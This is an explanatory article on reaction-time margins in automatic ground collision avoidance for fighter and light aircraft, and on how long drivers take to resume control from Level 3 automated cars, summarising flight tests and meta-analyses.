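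The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written for developers of open-source versions, explains that to "do no harm", the system should switch itself off if the computer can't confirm that its orientation sensors are correct. Otherwise, an automatic manoeuvre could fly a safe aircraft into the ground. The manoeuvre itself must also not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or put it out of control.

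The second priority exists because pilots will switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of collisions if left on, but interrupts so often that pilots turn it off on 30% of the flights where they would have needed it. It then prevents only about 69%. A version that prevents 90% and is never turned off would save more lives. Fighter pilots are especially likely to experience unwanted recoveries because they dive at the ground on purpose far more often than by accident.

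A system that never acted would satisfy the first two priorities, so the designers needed a target for the third. They aimed to prevent up to 98% of the accidents in the historical record. Ranking that goal third meant accepting some preventable crashes so that pilots would leave the system on.

### The 1.5-second finding

To avoid nuisance activations, the designers had to know how late a recovery must start for pilots not to find it too early. Earlier efforts had tried to define this point by height above the ground. In 1997, American and Swedish engineers began flight tests that measured it by time rather than height.

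Niedober and colleagues describe tests in which pilots flew towards the ground under different conditions and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had accidentally pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots found an automatic recovery acceptable if it used much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last point at which a hard recovery would still miss the ground.

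The time left before that point is the available reaction time. In a steady dive it is

$$t = \frac{h - h_{\text{min}}}{v}$$

where $h$ is the height above the ground, $h_{\text{min}}$ is the lowest height at which a recovery can start and still succeed, and $v$ is the rate of descent.

An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 420 knots descends 500 feet a second. It needs about 1,100 feet to pull out if its wings are already level, it reaches 5 g at once and its speed stays constant.

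| Available reaction time | Height above the ground | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1,850 ft | A pilot who intends to recover starts by now |
| 0.8 s | 1,500 ft | Earliest automatic recovery |
| 0.25 s | 1,225 ft | Latest automatic recovery |
| 0 s | 1,100 ft | Last moment at which a 5-g recovery can succeed |

Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that her team designed the system to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time. At 500 feet a second, the automatic recovery therefore starts at least 350 feet lower than the pilot's would have.

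Burns also described the pilots' limit as about 1.5 seconds "from impact", which is imprecise. In this example, an aircraft 1.5 seconds from impact is at 750 feet, too low for a 5-g pull-up to prevent a crash.

The 1.5 seconds also limits how inaccurate the system can be. Engineers start the recovery slightly early in case the map, the navigation or the predicted path is wrong, and they call the time available for this the nuisance budget. A 200-foot allowance for error uses 0.4 seconds when the aircraft is descending at 500 feet a second, but 2 seconds at 100 feet a second, which is over the budget. So the system needs a more accurate map for shallow descents than for steep ones.

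The pilots could see the ground coming and chose when to pull up rather than reacting to a signal, so the 1.5 seconds is not a response time. Designers have to worry about the boldest pilots, rather than the slowest crews as in a reactor control room, because a threshold set at the average pilot's limit would interrupt everyone willing to go lower. The gap between 1.5 and 0.8 seconds gives some protection against such interruptions.

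### The flight-test risk scale

Test teams use a closely related measure to judge how dangerous a planned dive is. In 2009, the test pilot David Cooley died when his F-22 had too little height to recover from a supersonic dive. His colleagues were surprised that even a 9-g recovery from a vertical dive at 1.6 times the speed of sound needs about 13,000 feet. Existing rules of thumb, such as a maximum dive angle for each altitude, did not work at such speeds.

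William Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, proposed a replacement called the time safety margin. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016) defines it as the time an aircraft could continue along the most dangerous part of its planned path before the planned recovery would fail. It is a planning figure that assumes the worst permitted speed, angle and height, whereas available reaction time describes the aircraft's actual situation in flight.

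The rules that followed Cooley's death set these categories. The heights are the margin at 500 feet a second and don't include the height needed for the recovery.

| Time safety margin | Height margin | Initial risk rating | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 s or more | 4,000 ft or more | Low | Routine planning |
| 4–8 s | 2,000–4,000 ft | Low | Extra training, and practice with larger margins first |
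| 2.5–4 s | 1,250–2,000 ft | Medium | Simulator rehearsal and a back-up call to recover |
| 1.5–2.5 s | 750–1,250 ft | High | A further back-up for the decision to recover |
| Under 1.5 s | Under 750 ft | High | A fully tested automatic recovery system |

The Air Force command responsible for testing later stopped authorising the last category without a waiver.

Gray took the boundaries at 4, 2.5 and 1.5 seconds from the Auto GCAS flight tests. The test team had researched human reaction times in the mid-1990s and used them to set its own risk levels. Gray first considered a boundary at 10 seconds, but chose 8 after looking at real training programmes. He states that the risk ratings rest on reaction times and the judgment of the people involved, not on statistical analysis.

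Gray's own check shows that the ratings poorly match the probabilities attached to them. Under the Air Force's definitions, high risk begins at one crash in 1,000 and medium risk at one in a million. Gray assumed that actual margins follow a bell curve and that 2% of dives fall below the planned worst case. The typical dive would then need a margin of 6.9 seconds for the 4-second boundary to mean one crash in a million, and 7.1 seconds for the 2.5-second boundary to mean one in 1,000. Margins would therefore have to vary more in the more dangerous dives, even though crews prepare most carefully for those.

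The scale is still useful for deciding how much preparation a dive needs, which is what Gray mainly intended, but it gives little support for any particular crash probability.

Gray also reports a small test of the boundaries, in which qualified fighter pilots flew several weapons-delivery patterns in a T-38 trainer. They were uncomfortable with a margin of 4 seconds, and none went below 3 seconds without pulling up earlier than planned. The Auto GCAS test pilots tolerated 1.5 seconds. The figures aren't directly comparable because the aircraft and the measures differed, but the result suggests that a recovery starting at 0.8 seconds would rarely interrupt an ordinary fighter pilot.

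### Test flights and saved pilots

Testing a system that acts with less than a second to spare is dangerous because it might fail to act. In the 1990s, test teams raised the ground level in the terrain database so that the aircraft recovered above an imaginary surface. Skoog's 2009 plan had crews fly the first runs with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then reduce it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. If the control room called an abort before the automatic recovery began, the pilot was to recover by hand.

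The test crews therefore always had more time to save themselves than the finished system would leave a squadron pilot. They also used the runs to check the simulation, which engineers needed to judge recoveries with smaller margins.

The Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA completed 103 test flights before handing the work to the fighter programmes in 2010. An earlier test F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. Skoog credits the system with preventing the loss of that aircraft in 1995.

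The system saved its first pilot in November 2014, during a steep strafing attack. After it activated, the pilot joined in and pulled 7 g. Air Force Magazine says he levelled out at 1,680 feet, about 1,300 feet higher than the system would have managed alone, but the same article elsewhere gives the height as just over 500 feet. The "last moment" depends on the recovery the engineers assume, because a pilot who pulls 7 g can start slightly later than an autopilot that pulls 5 g.

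A second save followed within two months, over the Mediterranean. Later counts show how the total grew:

| When | Pilots saved | Aircraft saved |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2015 | 2 | 2 |
| By 2019 | 8 | 7 |
| By May 2020 | 10 | 9 |

Altunkaya and Özkol give the 2019 count. Defence Blog reports the 2020 count from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. More than 600 F-16s had the system at that time. Air Force Reserve Command describes the rescue of one pilot, who was training with an Arizona Air National Guard squadron. The total may well be higher by now. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) says the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, but gives no new count.

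Nobody can prove that a pilot the system is credited with saving would otherwise have crashed. However, it activates so late that a pilot who had noticed the danger would normally have pulled up already, which makes such claims more credible than they would be for a system that acted five seconds earlier. The FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into terrain in the more than eight years since the Air Force installed the system. This presumably refers only to aircraft with the system, since two F-16 pilots died in such accidents in late 2014, when installation was just beginning.

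### Trust and override

Pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so its value depends on their trust. Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015). The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons that showed when it was about to act, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their training.

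Niedober and colleagues asked pilots and engineers how much automation they would accept on the ten-step scale. 65% of the pilots and 80% of the engineers chose the seventh step, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person. The sixth step gives the pilot a limited time to veto the action, but a diving fighter has no time for this.

These pilots had watched the system work and knew the people who built it, so squadron pilots may trust it less. Data on how often squadrons switch it off would be stronger evidence than interviews. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots could trust the system too much, using the chevrons to judge how low they can go or flying more aggressively because they expect it to save them. Either habit would use up the margin that the design relies on.

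During a recovery, the pilot can pull harder than the autopilot, as the first saved pilot did, and can also override the system. Pulling harder adds protection, much as reactor operators may start an extra pump. Overriding the system is much riskier because it stops the recovery, and if the recovery began with half a second left, the pilot has no more than that to reverse the decision. A disoriented pilot who feels the aircraft roll unexpectedly may be the most tempted to override it.

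The argument for keeping the override is that the computer can also be wrong. A bad map or faulty sensor could trigger a pull-up into another aircraft or in the wrong direction. Altunkaya and Özkol count the pilot's ability to intervene as part of doing no harm. The override protects only a pilot who is alert enough to use it, so the system also has to monitor its own sensors and avoid acting on doubtful data.

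### A version for light aircraft

Light aircraft do not climb as well as fighters, and their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. These aircraft may need to turn away from high ground instead of climbing over it, so the designs that the FAA VAIL Project describes choose between a straight climb and climbing turns to the left or right.

In research for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) considered how a manufacturer could get such a system approved for single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds (2,700 kg). In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, they judged it acceptable for the system to act with 4 to 10 seconds of available reaction time if the pilot is unaware of the danger and disoriented.

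They based this on limited flight tests and three comparisons. Highly trained test pilots reach medium risk at 4 seconds on Gray's scale. Airline pilots have about 5 seconds to respond to a collision-avoidance command. Existing terrain warnings leave at least 4 to 9 seconds when an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet a minute. None of these figures measures how long a disoriented private pilot takes to recover, so the range is only a reasonable starting point. LeClair and colleagues describe the probabilities attached to Gray's scale as "by no means validated statistically".

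The aircraft loses about as much height in 10 seconds of slow descent as the fighter does in 0.8 seconds. At 2,000 feet a minute, an aircraft descends 130 feet in 4 seconds and 330 feet in 10, while the F-16 in the earlier example covers 400 feet in 0.8 seconds. Map errors also take up more time in a slow descent, since an allowance of 100 feet uses 3 seconds at this rate.

#### Better than the average pilot

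LeClair and colleagues argue that the system only has to avoid the ground more reliably than an average pilot would from the same point. The risk of a crash is already high enough by the time the system acts that it doesn't have to be perfect. (Their formal requirement compares the system's chance of success with the pilot's chance of a crash, but their explanation shows that they mean to compare failure rates.) If an average pilot would crash once in 1,000 such situations, a system that fails less often would improve safety.

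The argument is sound but incomplete, because an average can hide two very different groups. Suppose one pilot in ten is disoriented at that point and has a 50% chance of crashing, while the other nine are alert and each have a 0.1% chance. The average risk is 5.1%, so a system that fails 1% of the time looks like a large improvement. It is an improvement for the disoriented pilots, but the alert ones would be ten times as likely to crash as if they flew the recovery themselves, unless they could take control when the system failed.

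Waiting longer helps separate alert pilots from those who need help, because the alert ones pull up themselves. The fighter system separates them very effectively, more so than a light-aircraft system that acts at 10 seconds.

The comparison also has to include crashes that the system causes. LeClair and colleagues therefore borrow a risk ratio from airborne collision avoidance:

$$R = \frac{N + U + I}{C}$$

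Here $C$ is the number of collisions that would happen without the system. With the system, $N$ collisions happen that it cannot prevent, $U$ happen although it tries to prevent them, and $I$ happen because it acts when there is no danger. If $C$ is 100 and $N$, $U$ and $I$ are 10, 5 and 3, the ratio is 0.18, so the system reduces collisions by 82%.

#### Unneeded activations on 30% of flights

Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, tested NASA's software for light aircraft. In more than 60,000 simulated situations, it prevented 98.5% of collisions. When they ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours, it would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30% of the flights, especially near airports.

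That is roughly 0.8 unneeded activations an hour, counting at least one per affected flight. LeClair and colleagues set a goal of one in 1,000 hours for cruising flight over mountains, and no more than one in 10 hours for continuous low flying there. Their 53 test flights with NASA's software had produced few nuisance activations, but those flights totaled only 61 hours, and the software may have behaved differently on ordinary flights. Hook and colleagues also had to reconstruct details such as the bank angle from broadcast aircraft positions, and errors in the data caused at least one false activation.

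The activations near airports show that time alone can't distinguish a good landing from a crash. Gray notes that even a normal landing has a margin of only a few seconds, so the software also has to recognise when the aircraft is approaching a runway and avoid activating. In the replayed flights it sometimes failed to do this, for example when pilots touched down and took off again or practised emergency landings. Suppressing activation more often would reduce these cases, but it would also remove protection from a pilot who becomes disoriented on approach.

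#### Disconnecting the system

LeClair and colleagues require a manual disconnect, so that a pilot can take over at once if the system acts wrongly. The disconnect is important because they would permit activations that create a danger of collision up to once in 10,000 flight hours near airports. If these happened that often and one in ten ended in a fatal crash, the system would cause one fatal accident in 100,000 flight hours near airports, which is about the rate American general aviation now has from all causes.

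In daylight and clear weather, a pilot can usually see when an automatic climb is unnecessary and disconnect it. In cloud, the pilot first has to check the other instruments, and may disconnect a correct recovery by mistake. LeClair and colleagues therefore want the visual warning to stay on after a disconnection while the terrain remains a threat. A light-aircraft pilot who sees that warning may still have time to pull up, because several seconds remain instead of a fraction of one.

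## Automated cars: how long drivers take to resume control

The F-16's ground-avoidance system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground. An automated car may have to return control while it is still heading toward danger, because it signals the driver to take over when it encounters a situation it can't handle. Whether this is safe depends on how quickly a person who has been reading or playing a game can start driving again.

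SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the driver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing automatically | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watch the road constantly and step in unprompted |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | Resume control on request, but may look away until then |
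| 4 | Drives itself in certain conditions, and stops safely if nobody responds | Nothing in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

Level 3 is therefore the only level at which the driver may look away but must still be ready to resume control. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a paradox that has delayed the approval of such cars. The paper adds that the difference between Levels 2 and 3 can lie in who accepts responsibility rather than in the technology.

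### Braking times when the driver is already driving

The baseline is the response time of a driver who is steering and watching the road. Green's much-cited 2000 review put the typical braking response at 0.70 to 0.75 seconds if the driver knows when and where the signal will come. It gave 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal, such as another car's brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as an object moving suddenly into the car's path. Summala objected that these figures ignored urgency. When drivers were about four seconds from hitting an unexpected obstacle, they braked after 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average.

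Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times?*, took the objection further with recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes. As a car gets closer to the one in front, the image of that car in the driver's eye grows. If the image has size $\theta$ and grows at the rate $\dot\theta$, then

$$\frac{\dot\theta}{\theta} \approx \frac{1}{\text{time to collision}}$$

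Drivers typically began to brake less than a second after this ratio reached a certain level, and sooner in more urgent situations.

In the example of the two cars on the motorway, 50 metres apart at 100 km/h, suppose the driver behind always brakes 0.7 seconds after the time to collision falls to 5 seconds. If the car in front brakes hard, at 8 m/s², the driver brakes 1.8 seconds after its brake lights come on. If it brakes gently, at 2 m/s², the driver brakes after 4.4 seconds. The driver is equally quick both times, but the response time measured from the brake lights is more than twice as long when the car in front brakes gently.

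*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that in real traffic there is often no clear moment from which to measure a driver's response time. Markkula's results also describe only drivers who looked at the road in time. The researchers excluded 11 events in which the driver was still looking away at the moment of collision or closest approach, and 13 in which the driver's eyes had been closed.

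A takeover request gives researchers a much clearer starting point. They usually measure from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering, and call this interval the takeover time.

### What 129 studies found

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These yielded 520 average response times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Individual drivers must have varied even more than these averages, which some later papers mistakenly describe as 520 individual cases.

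The researchers analysed the data in three ways:

- They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone in their hands. Since little else differed, the gap between the two averages is good evidence of cause and effect.
- They correlated 18 features of the experiments with response times across all the studies. This uses far more data but can mislead. For example, experiments with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants.
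- They fitted a statistical model that used all the data and allowed each study to have its own baseline.

The table shows how much each factor changed the average response time. The model's figures are changes from 2.15 seconds, the response time in a typical case where the situation is urgent, the request includes a sound and the driver is looking at a screen with both hands free.

| Factor | Paired comparisons | Model |
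|---|---|---|
| More time available, or low urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Sound in the request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration in the request | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Second request instead of first | −1.00 s | Not included |

(The paired comparisons for traffic, sound and vibration rest on five studies or fewer, and those for sound and vibration are with a purely visual request.)

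The correlations also linked low urgency and handheld devices to slow responses. The model's figure for handheld devices is smaller partly because its baseline is an urgent situation, in which drivers respond faster. The model's factors multiply rather than add, so holding a device lengthens any response by about 26%, which adds more seconds to a slow response than to a fast one. For a driver holding a device in traffic with no urgency, the model predicts an average response time of 5.2 seconds.

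Tests on real roads, in which a hidden human driver simulated the automation, also suggest that drivers respond faster when their hands are free. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues report in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance* that drivers took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation when they were reading a magazine, but 3.5 seconds when they were playing Tetris on a mounted screen. Drivers who had turned round to search a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds. Shi and Bengler (2022) looked only at Level 3 in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*. They found that having to put something down slowed drivers about twice as much as having a visual task, relative to the spread in response times.

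Age had no consistent effect in Zhang's analysis. Older groups were slightly slower across all the studies, but not consistently slower in the six experiments that compared age groups directly. Some of those experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but they may drive more cautiously or get less absorbed in other tasks. Few participants were over 80, so the result may not apply to that age group.

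A later meta-analysis of 51 studies, by Sekadakis and Yannis, partly disagrees. NRSO, the road safety observatory of the National Technical University of Athens, published a summary. These are its main effects on response time:

| Factor | Change in response time |
|---|---|
| Takeover request instead of none | −64.7% |
| Head-up display | −14.8% |
| Each step up in traffic volume | −10.8% |
| Each extra second in the time budget | +1.8% |
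| Each extra lane | +14.2% |
| Unequal numbers of men and women | +14.3% |
| Urgent request | +36.7% |

Traffic and urgency have the opposite effects to those in Zhang's analysis. An unequal mix of men and women also has an effect, but the mix of participants can hardly slow down an individual driver. That effect probably reflects some other difference between the experiments, and the same could be true of the effects of traffic and urgency. Zhang's paired comparisons are better evidence on traffic and urgency because they compare conditions within the same experiment. In one experiment by Körber, for example, young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic.

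### Why slow drivers fall further behind

Zhang and colleagues also found that response times varied more in groups with a longer average response time, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. Drivers who braked for a bright red stop sign had a mean of 0.87 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. Drivers with the 60-second countdown had a mean of 19.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds.

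Anything that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers more. Suppose response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 2.5 seconds and a $\sigma$ of 0.5, and that holding a phone makes every response 50% longer. The mean rises by 1.4 seconds, from 2.8 to 4.2, but the 95th percentile rises by 2.8 seconds, from 5.7 to 8.5. If a designer added only 1.4 seconds to the time budget, more drivers would respond too late than before.

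The correlation cannot show how many drivers will be extremely late. Zhang and colleagues warn that very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, may cause crashes, and that their analysis is unsuitable for setting a safe time budget. Some experiments also left out drivers who never responded, which makes the average response times too low.

A poor alert can make the slowest drivers take much longer to resume control. In one experiment that Jarosch and colleagues describe, some drivers missed a purely visual request while they were busy with another visual task. The 95th percentile of the time to resume control was 20.1 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds when drivers noticed requests more reliably. Jarosch and colleagues recommend requests that combine several kinds of signal.

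Takeover times also vary widely when nothing is urgent. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to read a newspaper or watch the system until it prompted them to resume control. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017). The median was 4.6 seconds without the newspaper and 6.1 seconds with it. A design that allowed only the median time would have given the slowest drivers far too little, if they really needed as long as they took.

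### Five seconds against seven

Researchers often give drivers a time budget of 7 seconds, a figure that comes largely from a 2013 experiment in a BMW simulator. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues studied how early a car must alert a driver who is paying no attention to the road.

Thirty-two BMW employees, with an average age of 28, rode in a simulated automated car at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it signalled for help. They did a demanding visual task on a tablet, which half of them held. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. At that moment, a tone and an icon signalled the driver to take over. Half the participants were 5 seconds (167 metres) from the crash, and the other half were 7 seconds (233 metres) from it. They could brake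 to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty.

A separate group drove the same route by hand, with no tablet and no warning. The researchers dropped four people from the automated group because the crash had caught their attention in an unusual way, and four from the manual group because of motion sickness or technical problems.

| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
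|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| First of either | 2.10 s | 2.89 s | 1.23 s | – |
| Time left before the crash | 2.9 s | 4.1 s | 3.8 s | – |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

(The 1.23 seconds leaves out one driver who acted before the crash was visible. Peak acceleration includes braking and swerving.)

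Drivers given 5 seconds responded faster but less well than those given 7. Three of the 5-second group stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The 7-second group braked less often and were more likely just to steer round the crash. However, the difference in peak acceleration between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance.

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over from automation had slightly more time left after their first action than manual drivers given 5 seconds, yet their peak acceleration was about twice as high. With only five manual drivers this is weak evidence, but it suggests that two extra seconds did not make up for having ignored the traffic. Gold and colleagues found that the effects of automation were still visible at 7 seconds, so their experiment gives little support to later researchers who treat 7 seconds as enough.

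### More time, slower responses

Drivers with 7 seconds responded 0.79 seconds later than those with 5, which used up about 40% of the extra time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, list other experiments that varied the time budget, including those led by Clark, Dogan, Huang, Shahini and Wu:

| Experiment | Time budgets (s) | Average response times (s) |
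|---|---|---|
| Clark, 2017 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 |
| Dogan, 2021 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 |
| Huang, 2022 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 |
| Shahini, 2023 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 |
| Wu, 2024 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 |

In most of these experiments, drivers took longer to resume control when they had more time available, but the effect was uneven and seems to level off. Its size is also uncertain. With Sekadakis and Yannis's figure of 1.8% per second, increasing the available time from 5 to 7 seconds would lengthen responses by only about 4%, whereas Gold found an increase of 38%.

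Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern using Summala's distinction between drivers' ability to respond quickly and their motivation to do so. With plenty of time, drivers may check the mirrors or adjust their seat before they take over. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a median delay of 2.1 to 3.5 extra seconds when drivers have no need to hurry. Reactor operators may likewise wait during a slow event until they clearly have to act.

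Setting a time budget from measured response times is therefore circular, because the times partly depend on the budget in the experiment. Drivers took an average of 20 seconds in the test with the 60-second countdown, but only 3 seconds in Gold's experiment. Both averages are correct, but neither is a fixed limit on how quickly people can respond.

Short time budgets also distort the data by cutting off the slowest responses. If the car reaches the obstacle after 7 seconds, researchers can't record a successful response at 9 seconds. They record a crash or a missing value instead, and if they then drop that driver, the average response time comes out too low. Long budgets can distort the data in the other direction by making drivers look slower than they have to be.

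Some of the delay is physical. A driver who has turned towards the back seat has to turn round again, however urgent the request. But drivers in a hurry can skip a mirror check, which shortens the measured response time but makes the lane change more dangerous.

A better test is to fix a time budget, count how many drivers handle the hazard safely, and repeat with other budgets. This measures whether drivers succeed in the conditions the design would create, so it doesn't matter whether they could have responded faster.

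Slower responses do not mean that a longer budget is wasted. If a driver starts braking after $t$ seconds with a time budget $B$ at a speed $v$, the steady deceleration needed to stop before the obstacle is

$$a = \frac{v}{2(B - t)}$$

At 120 km/h, a driver who has a 5-second time budget and brakes after 2.06 seconds must decelerate at 5.7 m/s², which is hard braking. A driver who has 7 seconds and brakes after 3.10 seconds must decelerate at only 4.3 m/s².

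### Hands, control and awareness

A driver holding the wheel may not yet be controlling the car well, and one who is may not know what is in the next lane. Gold's experiment measured signs of all three. The simulator detected when drivers touched the wheel. Turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way counted as a deliberate input. Peak acceleration showed how smoothly drivers handled the car, and cameras and an eye tracker showed whether they checked for other traffic.

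A year later, two of the researchers published times for the earlier steps, using the same two time budgets. Drivers looked at the road after 0.7 seconds with a 5-second budget and 0.9 seconds with a 7-second budget. They touched the wheel after 1.5 and 1.8 seconds. In Gold's experiment, the first deliberate input came after 2.1 and 2.9 seconds, so drivers had their hands on the wheel for about 0.6 and 1.1 seconds before that input.

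Drivers took even longer to regain awareness of the traffic around them. Many of those who changed lanes used the side mirror and the indicator, but only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot. Nobody hit another car, because the researchers had left the middle lane empty. If there had been a car in the blind spot, some of these apparently successful lane changes could have ended in a collision.

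Some studies of takeover time stop the clock when drivers touch the wheel or press a button, and others when drivers first brake or steer on purpose. In their review, Liang and colleagues prefer the second definition, partly because getting hands and feet ready takes a similar time across situations and may be mostly reflex. Even deliberate braking or steering doesn't prove that the driver has understood the traffic.

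Jarosch and colleagues describe two experiments showing that response time can fail to reveal a difference in attention. In one, drivers who had been playing Tetris looked at the road 2 seconds later than drivers who had been listening to an audiobook, but the two groups touched the wheel and switched off the automation at about the same time. The Tetris players therefore had less time to look at the road before they took over. In the other, drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news were not significantly delayed, but they steered less well afterwards.

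Drivers also take much longer to return their attention to the road than their hands to the wheel. In another road test with a hidden human driver, for up to 15 seconds after the request to take over, participants looked at the road ahead less than they did when driving manually. Some of their glances elsewhere were useful, such as checking the instruments to see whether the automation was off, but a driver looking at the dashboard can miss a car braking ahead.

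Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter response times were associated with harder braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. The faster responses probably did not cause all of this, because drivers respond fastest when a crash is closest, and they then have to brake or swerve hard. Ranking alerts or car designs by response time alone could favour the ones that startle drivers into acting before they have looked.

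### Looking for a sufficient time budget

Recent research has moved from asking how fast drivers respond to asking how much time they should have. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, propose that the car should predict each driver's response time and add a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows:

$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted response time} + \text{buffer}$$

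In a simulator study at 100 km/h, 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 each received nine requests to resume control, all 7 seconds before a collision. The requests came in three densities of traffic and with three levels of a memory task. Seven seconds was enough for everyone to avoid the collision, but in denser traffic drivers braked and steered more sharply, came closer to a collision and felt less safe.

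Drivers did best when they had 5 or 6 seconds left after their first deliberate input, but the experiment can't establish that a buffer of that length improves performance. Every driver had the same 7 seconds, so those with 5 or 6 seconds left were the ones who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds. They may have done better because they were more alert or had an easier situation. To measure the buffer's effect, researchers would have to vary the time budget independently.

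After each request, the drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than 7 seconds. The relation between the preferred budget and the median response time $t$ was roughly

$$B = 0.86\,t + 6.14$$

A driver who responds in 2 seconds would prefer about 8 seconds, and one who takes 5 seconds would prefer a little over 10. Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to a predicted response time of up to 3 seconds and 5.30 seconds to a longer one. The rule's average error in matching drivers' preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. But the rule can give a slightly slower driver less time. A driver predicted to need 2.9 seconds gets 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to need 3.1 gets only 8.4. No participant experienced a time budget set by the rule, and drivers' preferences don't measure how much time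 safety requires.

The 2026 review by the same researchers finds that experimenters have recommended budgets between 5 and 15 seconds, on average 6 seconds longer than the response time. That average may depend on which budgets they tested. In 8 of the 11 experiments that the review lists, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or a longer one. If those experimenters had tested 12 seconds instead of 7 or 8, the average might well have been higher.

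The review also proposes that results improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm or return to what they were doing. Experiments provide good evidence for the improvement with short budgets, but the decline is less certain. One experiment tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and found 10 seconds acceptable. In another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Whether a budget is too long seems to depend on the driver and on whether the researchers care most about safety, comfort or efficiency.

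A car can give the driver any of these time budgets only if it detects the problem early enough. At 120 km/h, it travels 333 metres in 10 seconds. An adaptive budget is therefore useful for a motorway exit or a road closure that the car knows about in advance, but not for another car that suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues accept this limit. When another car cuts in suddenly, the automated car has to respond itself.

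### Simulators and real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies in Zhang's analysis used a real car. People in a simulator know they can't be hurt, so they may not hurry. But like reactor operators in a simulator, they expect trouble, so they may be more prepared than someone on a dull commute. Because these effects work in opposite directions, nobody can correct for them with a single factor.

Repeating takeover requests makes drivers look faster. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in several conditions. Drivers responded about a second faster to their second request than to their first, and about another half second faster when they could predict the request. A car owner who gets one request a month has much less practice than a participant who gets nine in one session.

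Soares and colleagues reviewed 36 simulator studies and noted that many used participants who were easy to recruit. Universities often recruit students, and Gold recruited colleagues of one of the researchers. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no other task for the driver, had shorter response times and fewer crashes. Such tests probably make Level 3 driving look easier than it is, because much of its appeal is that drivers are free to do something else.

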